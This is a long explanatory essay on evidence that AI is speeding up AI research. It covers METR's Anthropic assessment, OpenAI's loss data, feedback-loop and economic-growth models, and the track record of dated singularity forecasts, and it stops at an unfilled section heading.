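Until developers run experiments like these, the best evidence of AI's effect on AI research comes from their internal records. Outsiders rarely see these, but in August 2026 Anthropic opened many of its own to the evaluation organisation METR. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

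### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The material also included scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up and its forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI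 companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also has evidence it could not publish, and judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast. It would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

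The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because analysts can draw the trend lines in several defensible ways. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz says recent internal models raised it to 1.9 from an earlier estimate of about 1.7. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

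METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. If the 80% guess is right, AI has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure to revise its forecasts. METR also found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

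Readers can examine the trend in AECI, but they have to rely on METR's judgment about its cause because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and it said that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to describe the kinds of evidence removed, which include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

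METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. It said one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might lead companies to deny it access in future.

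The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version, which METR read, Anthropic put the speed-up just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

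### Could something else explain the speed-up?

In 2024, developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which greatly improved their scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models seemed to be driving it.

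On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024 and then stayed steady. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply went through the same change later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup in 2024, because the agents were not yet good enough. If AI assistance were the main cause of Anthropic's speedup, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time.

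This would also explain METR's lower ratio for the industry as a whole, because OpenAI was already moving at its faster pace for most of METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist about late 2025, but they disagree about what has kept progress fast since then. METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the things Anthropic removed.

A single large improvement can also look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the scores fit quite well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump alone does not fit the data. On this reading, progress has still accelerated, but by less than METR's headline figure.

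### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. AI has sped up progress in algorithms but not the supply of chips, so algorithmic efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If algorithms used to provide half of the growth, they would now have to improve three times as fast, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. If they used to provide two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 to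 allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it.

Algorithmic progress requires experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and can partly replace each other, so the rate of progress is proportional to √(labour × experimental compute). If experimental compute grows no faster than before, making algorithms improve twice as fast requires four times as much labour, and three times as fast requires nine times as much.

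Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In the past, developers kept up by hiring more people and buying more chips. Growth in human staff has not sped up, so AI has to provide more and more extra labour to keep progress at its new rate. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the research uplift may have reached a factor of about ten, though she is very uncertain about the figure.

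A tenfold uplift is a bigger gain than giving every researcher nine assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a world in which Anthropic's researchers get ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that the company could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

Her estimate is very sensitive to the overall speed-up. The table shows the results of her first two steps for several speed-ups, assuming that algorithms previously provided half of the growth. It leaves out her last step, which allows for discoveries becoming harder.

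| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Research uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

All four values are within the range METR considers unsurprising. The weight given to labour also matters. If labour counted for a third of research instead of half, the uplift would be the cube of the change in algorithmic progress, and doubling the overall pace would require a 27-fold uplift.

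Cotra's square-root formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute is 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, Forethought's ceiling on software progress would be twice the earlier pace, however much labour AI provided. If algorithms at Anthropic really are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and experimental compute is not growing any faster, the elasticity must be higher than 0.5.

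### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the perplexity of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely continuations. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that the figures would help competitors judge OpenAI's position, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures.

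*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses results for 13 models that OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, would normally predict a slowdown, because each doubling of computing power reduces the loss by less than the one before.

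Loss can fall seven times as fast without research going seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI may be catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, it produced a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have followed five or six months later, long enough for another full-size training run. OpenAI may therefore have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human discoveries at once, and used computing power that it couldn't use before. gw does not claim that this definitely happened, but thinks that anyone who credits AI should first rule it out. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of discoveries.

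Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

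Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index and another capability measure, MCI, show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models may differ in how much they gain from producing more output. All three had worked on Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also includes the phrase "getting harder to measure" about those capabilities.

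The loss figures are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually quickly in 2026, but they don't separate AI's contribution from the contributions of OpenAI's researchers and additional computing power.

### Code, surveys and research judgement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Daily output per engineer had been steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

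Coding is also only part of research. Suppose it takes up a third of a researcher's time. If extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, as labour and computing power can for each other in Cotra's formula, and the researcher keeps dividing the day in the same way, then eight times as much code multiplies total output by the cube root of eight, which is two. If extra code can't replace any of the other work, then even instant coding would raise output by only 50%, with all the saved time going to the other work.

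Thomas Kwa of METR made a more careful argument of this kind in July 2026. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its less polished research, he argued that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase implies an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. Cotra's higher figure is compatible with this, because researchers also use AI for other work and Cotra was writing four months later.

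Some of the additional code may not be very good. The same list describes a METR study of coding agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. That result is from March 2026 and concerns older agents, but it shows how much counting working code can overstate the amount of useful code.

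Surveys have a different weakness: people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. *wunan's Shortform* discusses an Anthropic survey in which heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean of more than 3x. Commenters suspected that these numbers were inflated, citing a METR study in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, even though the developers thought the tools had sped them up. Newer tools seem to speed developers up, but by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the study's original method had become unreliable.

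In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR judged the sample too small, the answer options too coarse, and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic used the survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research, but METR's criticisms would also apply to a survey suggesting that they could.

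Cotra mentions that Anthropic staff now informally report an uplift of about twelve from internal models, which she finds surprisingly close to her own estimate of ten. This supports her estimate only a little, because staff reports have tended to be too high and her own range is wide.

None of these figures show whether AI chooses the right experiments. *TasteVal*, the test of research judgement mentioned earlier, measures this more directly. Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so that the test would measure judgement and not coding skill. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.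 Eight tasks are a small sample of what researchers do. But if the result carries over to real projects, AI is getting more research out of each chip as well as adding labour, and the actual uplift in labour could be smaller than Cotra's formula implies.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can speed up research a great deal without setting off self-sustaining acceleration. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of how close the loop was to that point. They combined human labour, AI labour and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. The strength of the loop is then the product of three things:

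strength = (return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency)

Efficiency and effort are in logarithms, and the index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, its strength must be above 1. The first and third terms multiply to about 6.5, so each index point has to raise research effort by at least about 15% (1/6.5).

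With a value of 6.5, doubling research effort eventually raises the index by about 4.5 points, because 6.5 × ln 2 ≈ 4.5. The loop keeps going only if better models double research effort again over those 4.5 points, which requires growth of at least about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain from reports of how much AI helps engineers. Since the launch of coding agents, the index had risen by about 16 points and the uplift had reached about fourfold. That gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9% a point. The strength of the loop is therefore about 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6. Doubling research effort would produce models that increase that effort by about another 50%, and each later round would add less. The loop would have reached the threshold if the uplift over the same 16 points had been nearly twelvefold.

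Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, uses Cunningham and colleagues' model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), but concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but he saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the available measurements. He argues that developers have needed exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace, and that they may soon need better AI to do so as well. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his mind.

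METR's report came after both calculations and is much harder to reconcile with Naam's than with the other. Even a loop too weak to sustain itself speeds up progress while outside inputs keep growing. If its strength is *s*, each gain leads to a second gain *s* times as large, then a third *s*² times as large, and so on. Together they add up to 1 + *s* + *s*² + … times the first gain, which equals 1/(1 − *s*) when *s* is below 1. The table shows how much faster progress would eventually become if *s* stayed the same.

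| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ten times too weak) | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 (five times too weak) | 1.25 times |
| 0.41 | 1.7 times |
| 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2.3 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

Naam's figures imply that AI should have sped up progress by at most 25%. METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 70%, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.4. Naam could still be right if nostalgebraist's explanation accounts for most of Anthropic's speed-up, or if the launch of coding agents gave progress a one-off boost that will fade.

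METR's estimate does not show that the loop has passed the threshold. One would expect a roughly doubled pace from the loop that Cunningham and colleagues described, which is too weak to sustain itself, but also, for a while, from a loop that had only recently passed the threshold. Anthropic's staff and computing power grew throughout the period, so its record cannot show what would happen if that growth stopped.

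Cotra's higher uplift does not settle the question either. If the uplift had reached ten over the same 16 points, each point would have added about 14% to research effort, just short of the threshold. But models had improved since the earlier estimate, and with five more points the average drops to 11%. The most recent gains might still be above the threshold. A rise in uplift from four to ten would mean 18% a point if it took five points, but only 9% if it took ten. The two estimates also come from different methods, so part of the difference between them may not be real growth.

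Another problem is that Cotra's uplift applies only to labour, while the threshold applies to all research effort, including experimental compute. If labour counts for half of that effort, as she assumes, a tenfold uplift in labour multiplies total effort by √10, or about 3.2. That halves every percentage in the previous paragraph, so even the highest falls from 18% to 9%, below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' own 9% would also halve if the engineers' reports describe labour alone.

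The shape of the trend would be better evidence than any single estimate of uplift. METR compares two straight lines, one before October 2025 and a steeper one after it. If the feedback loop were sustaining itself, the trend after October 2025 should curve upwards. So far it looks roughly straight to nostalgebraist, but the data are sparse and cover only a year. A developer's internal estimates of algorithmic progress would show a curve sooner. METR has seen Anthropic's estimates but is not allowed to publish them.

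## Would the world change as fast as the AI did?

If AI progress at Anthropic accelerated, hospitals, building sites and armies might still keep changing at their usual pace. An explosion in what AI can do is a separate event from an explosion in economic output (the value of everything an economy produces) or a sudden shift in power. Output could lag by years, but power could shift sooner because a government or a criminal can use a new capability without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

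### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues call an AI capability narrow if it helps to improve algorithms, and broad if it raises economic output. Finding a cheaper way to train models, for example, helps an AI model to build its successor, but being good at calming angry customers does not. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes them but not broad ones.

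For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, they must keep benefiting enough from better algorithms. In the earlier example with an *r* of 1.25, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15%. Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency at first raises broad capability by 1%, but that this effect shrinks by 19% with every doubling. Each doubling of efficiency then lowers the growth rate of broad capability by about 7%, because 1.15 × 0.81 is about 0.93. Efficiency grows without limit, but broad capability never exceeds about 28 times its starting level.

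The effect might shrink because data for practical work is harder to get than data for AI research. It can take years, for example, to find out whether a manager made a good decision. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that ordinary increases in scale might therefore make AI better than people at optimising algorithms but not at practical work. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Even a narrow one would reach beyond AI research, since computers can also quickly check results in much of mathematics and programming.

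### Weak links

Even AI with broad capabilities would probably leave some work to people for a while. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argue that this work could hold back the whole economy. They draw on the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", in which industries with lagging productivity take up a growing share of spending as productivity rises elsewhere. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

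A building inspector might spend half of each day visiting sites and the other half writing a report on each visit. If AI writes every report instantly and for free, the inspector can spend the whole day on visits and inspect twice as many buildings, but no more than that, however good the AI becomes at writing. If every job were like this one and the change took ten years, output would grow by about an extra 7% a year over that decade, and then the extra growth would end.

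The US economy has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to Charles Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). Jones thinks AI could well accelerate that growth, but he expects "weak links", the essential tasks that improve least, to slow the acceleration. As an example, he notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

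In another paper, Jones's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law everywhere", has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, as the blogger Bayesian Investor reports in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). That rate would transform the economy, doubling its size in under six years. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30%, largely because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

### Feedback through the whole economy

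The limit on the inspector's output rises if machines learn to do site visits too. If the share of work that needs people halves every year, the limit doubles every year. But if that share stops falling at 5%, output can rise at most twentyfold. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore depend heavily on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several research sectors and two kinds of feedback. Advances in one sector speed up research in others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

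Progress in two sectors can accelerate when they are combined, even if it would not in either sector alone. Suppose a 1% gain in software makes software improve 0.8% faster and chips improve 0.4% faster. A 1% gain in chips makes chips improve 0.5% faster and software 0.4% faster. Alone, software falls 0.2 short of the threshold of 1 for acceleration, and chips fall 0.5 short. Combined, their progress accelerates if the product of the two cross-effects (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) exceeds the product of the two shortfalls (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). If the cross-effects were 0.3 each, their product would be only 0.09, and progress would slow.

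In the economists' simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of the other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent it as long as tasks were automated quickly enough. This doesn't contradict Jones, who expects slower automation. The simulation also assumes fully automated software research, which Anthropic had not achieved by October 2026, according to METR's evidence.

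In terms of money, growth explodes when each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

Automating production may matter more to the economy than automating research. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economic literature, conclude that machines able to build more machines without human labour would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Automated research would speed up this transformation but might not be enough to cause it. Wages could rise or fall, because workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger output.

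### Nordhaus's tests

An economy approaching such an explosion might show signs of it in advance. The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defines the singularity as a boundary after which growth rises sharply because improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy. He considers the key question to be how easily information technology can replace other inputs.

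Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the amount of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Economic growth speeds up even though innovation does not, because capital keeps improving and gradually earns a larger share of income.

Capital's share of income rises slowly. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises as the fifth root of effective capital per worker. A thousandfold increase in effective capital per worker multiplies the ratio by about four, which raises capital's share of income from a third to two-thirds. Improvements of 10% a year take about 72 years to compound to a thousandfold gain, though investment in more capital would shorten that time.

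Nordhaus derived six tests from this model. For instance, productivity growth should be accelerating, and capital's share of income should be heading for 100%. The data pointed the opposite way on four of the six, including productivity growth, which was slowing. He concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about his paper, interprets this as not before 2100.

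The tests are suited to detecting gradual change across the whole economy. They would miss a narrow acceleration inside a few AI companies, and they might give little warning of a broad one that began suddenly. Nordhaus also ran them before language models came into wide use, so we can learn little from his results about the effects of current AI.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as they argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. Companies have to turn new AI methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws may have to change before most of the benefits arrive. Because each stage takes time, Narayanan and Kapoor think their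 argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

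Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was no help in spotting cases that doctors had missed. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any person within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through trial and error, but over more than two decades, because developers could not safely let them make millions of mistakes on real roads.

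Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one. When AI makes a task cheap, people move on to tasks it cannot do, some of which may not exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that AI will take over a large part of the economy all at once.

They also argue that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, though their biology has hardly changed. So they think AI should be compared with people who use AI. A capable AI need not be powerful, since people can restrict what it can access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it.

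In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement can't remove many of the limits on AI's power, because those limits lie outside the system. A drug that AI designs overnight, for example, still has to go through trials in patients.

This reasoning is strongest for work that needs official permission or experiments on people. It is weaker for office work, where a capable enough AI could do much of the adapting itself. An electric motor could not help a factory owner redesign the factory, but an AI might help a company reorganise to use AI.

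### Adoption and productivity so far

In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point. People may also have access to a tool but rarely use it. ChatGPT had offered "thinking" models for almost a year before GPT-5 came out, yet fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

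These figures are old for AI, but newer ones also show small effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer staff.

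In May 2026, journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* also found little sign of upheaval. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's (2026) summary of his case, US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

Standard statistics miss some of the benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the value consumers get from chatbots, beyond what they pay, is substantially more than the revenue of the companies that provide them. But an economy-wide explosion would be hard to miss, and there is good evidence that AI had not caused one by mid-2026. That evidence does not count against a narrow acceleration, which could leave these figures largely unchanged.

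### Inside the AI companies

AI developers can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Their staff already know the tools, and most of their work takes place on computers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer also suggests that such companies can quickly change how they work.

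*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) predicted that automation would soon expand each leading developer's effective workforce from thousands to tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands. It also predicted that most outsiders would hardly notice the change at first, and that pundits would dismiss it as hype.

Some people conclude that slow adoption elsewhere hardly matters. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides, opens with a quotation to this effect. According to the quotation, medicine and law may adopt AI slowly, but automating AI research is "enough" because the automated researchers could then solve every remaining bottleneck. This is a good reason to think that a software loop could start without wider adoption. The rest of the claim depends on narrow progress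 becoming broad, and it treats the remaining obstacles as research problems. Some of them are not, because automated researchers might design a better surgical robot but could not make a hospital buy it.

Adoption also affects how long developers can keep adding computing power. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop from revenue to chips can work for a single company even if GDP barely changes. AI companies' revenues have roughly tripled each year, but outside investors have funded most of their spending. If customers adopt AI too slowly, investors may stop paying for larger data centres. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A software loop could still run on the chips developers already have.

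Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Power without wide adoption

A new capability can change who holds power long before it affects economic output. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption, and their original essay leaves out military AI. A small team with a much better hacking tool could use it immediately. Cunningham and colleagues warn that, if progress accelerated, even a small technical lead could become a large gap in power between companies or states. At the extreme, that gap would be a decisive strategic advantage. Some kinds of power would still take time to build, since an army with better drone designs needs factories to make the drones.

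Kapoor and Narayanan propose countering misuse through resilience, which means strengthening defences throughout society. But many of those defences have to be adopted by the same slow organisations. A hospital that takes ten years to change how it works may also be slow to secure its computers, while its attackers can switch to a better model the day it is released.

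## How far can dated forecasts of a singularity be trusted?

The time that hospitals and other slow organisations have to prepare depends on when AI begins to transform its own development. People have been forecasting that date since the 1960s. Some extend a historical trend until the curve becomes vertical, others model how AI will take over AI research, and still others collect expert opinions.

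### Extending a trend to infinity

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot predicted in the journal *Science* that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of past populations, going back to the time of Christ, and found a curve that fitted them:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

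Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The curve typically came within about 7% of the estimates. As *t* approaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the denominator shrinks to zero and the predicted population grows without limit.

In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues based their formula on the idea that people can communicate, so a larger population would cooperate better and grow faster. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, then d*N*/d*t* is proportional to *N*². Bostrom's equation takes the same form when intelligence gets easier to improve as it rises. With this kind of growth, each doubling takes about half of the time left before the singularity. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, by von Foerster's formula, a population that was doubling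 about every 30 years in 1960 would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The formula's projections were fairly accurate for about three decades, until about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, quoted by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. For the start of 2020, the formula gives about 27 billion people, but the actual population was below 8 billion. By October 2026 it was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

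No one could have predicted that choice from a good fit to past populations. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, which allowed for scatter in the data but not for the chance that the formula would stop applying. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30, and they themselves to within about ten. All these margins assume that the same curve holds to the end, so their narrowing does not show that the forecast was getting closer to the truth. The date is also less certain than it seems. In an interactive chart that accompanies *End of the world in 2026?*, moving the date to around 2100 and the exponent to 1.17 still gives a reasonable-looking fit.

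Von Foerster probably did not take the date literally. It was his birthday, and Cohen calls the choice of day a joke. His paper also called for some way of controlling births, with families of just over two children. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that he expected society to develop such a control. On this reading, the forecast described what would happen if conditions stayed the same, and they later changed.

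In *1960*, Alexander (2019) connects the failure to AI. In the old feedback loop, people improved technology, and better technology supported more people. Slower population growth broke the loop, but AI might restore it by letting money buy researchers directly. This is a reason to think hyperbolic growth could return, but it isn't a basis for a date. The new loop could also break, for example if compute for experiments ran short.

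### The dates given by Vinge and Kurzweil

Good wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, is still open. But he wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that deadline passed in 2023. He was right that automation would move into increasingly skilled work. Of the routes to superhuman intelligence he listed, AI has come much closer than computer networks that "wake up", links between brains and computers, or biological improvement of the brain.

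Kurzweil has made far more predictions, so he has more hits and more misses. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 1999 he expected people to dictate most text by 2009, but most people still typed. When he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009, he counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong graded a similar list and judged fewer than half to be true. Much of the gap between the two scores comes from how generously the graders interpreted vague predictions. The volunteers later judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 to be false.

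Kurzweil's most important dates, 2029 for AI that matches people and 2045 for the singularity, have not arrived yet. When he proposed the first in 1999, most AI researchers thought it was far too early. Some forecasters now expect such AI sooner than he does, which makes his date look more reasonable, but their forecasts cannot confirm his. His method relies on falling computing prices, which can help predict when a computer as powerful as the brain will become affordable, but not when anyone will know how to program it. The trend was still relevant, because computing power turned out to matter more than many of his critics expected.

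### How the AI 2027 scenario was built

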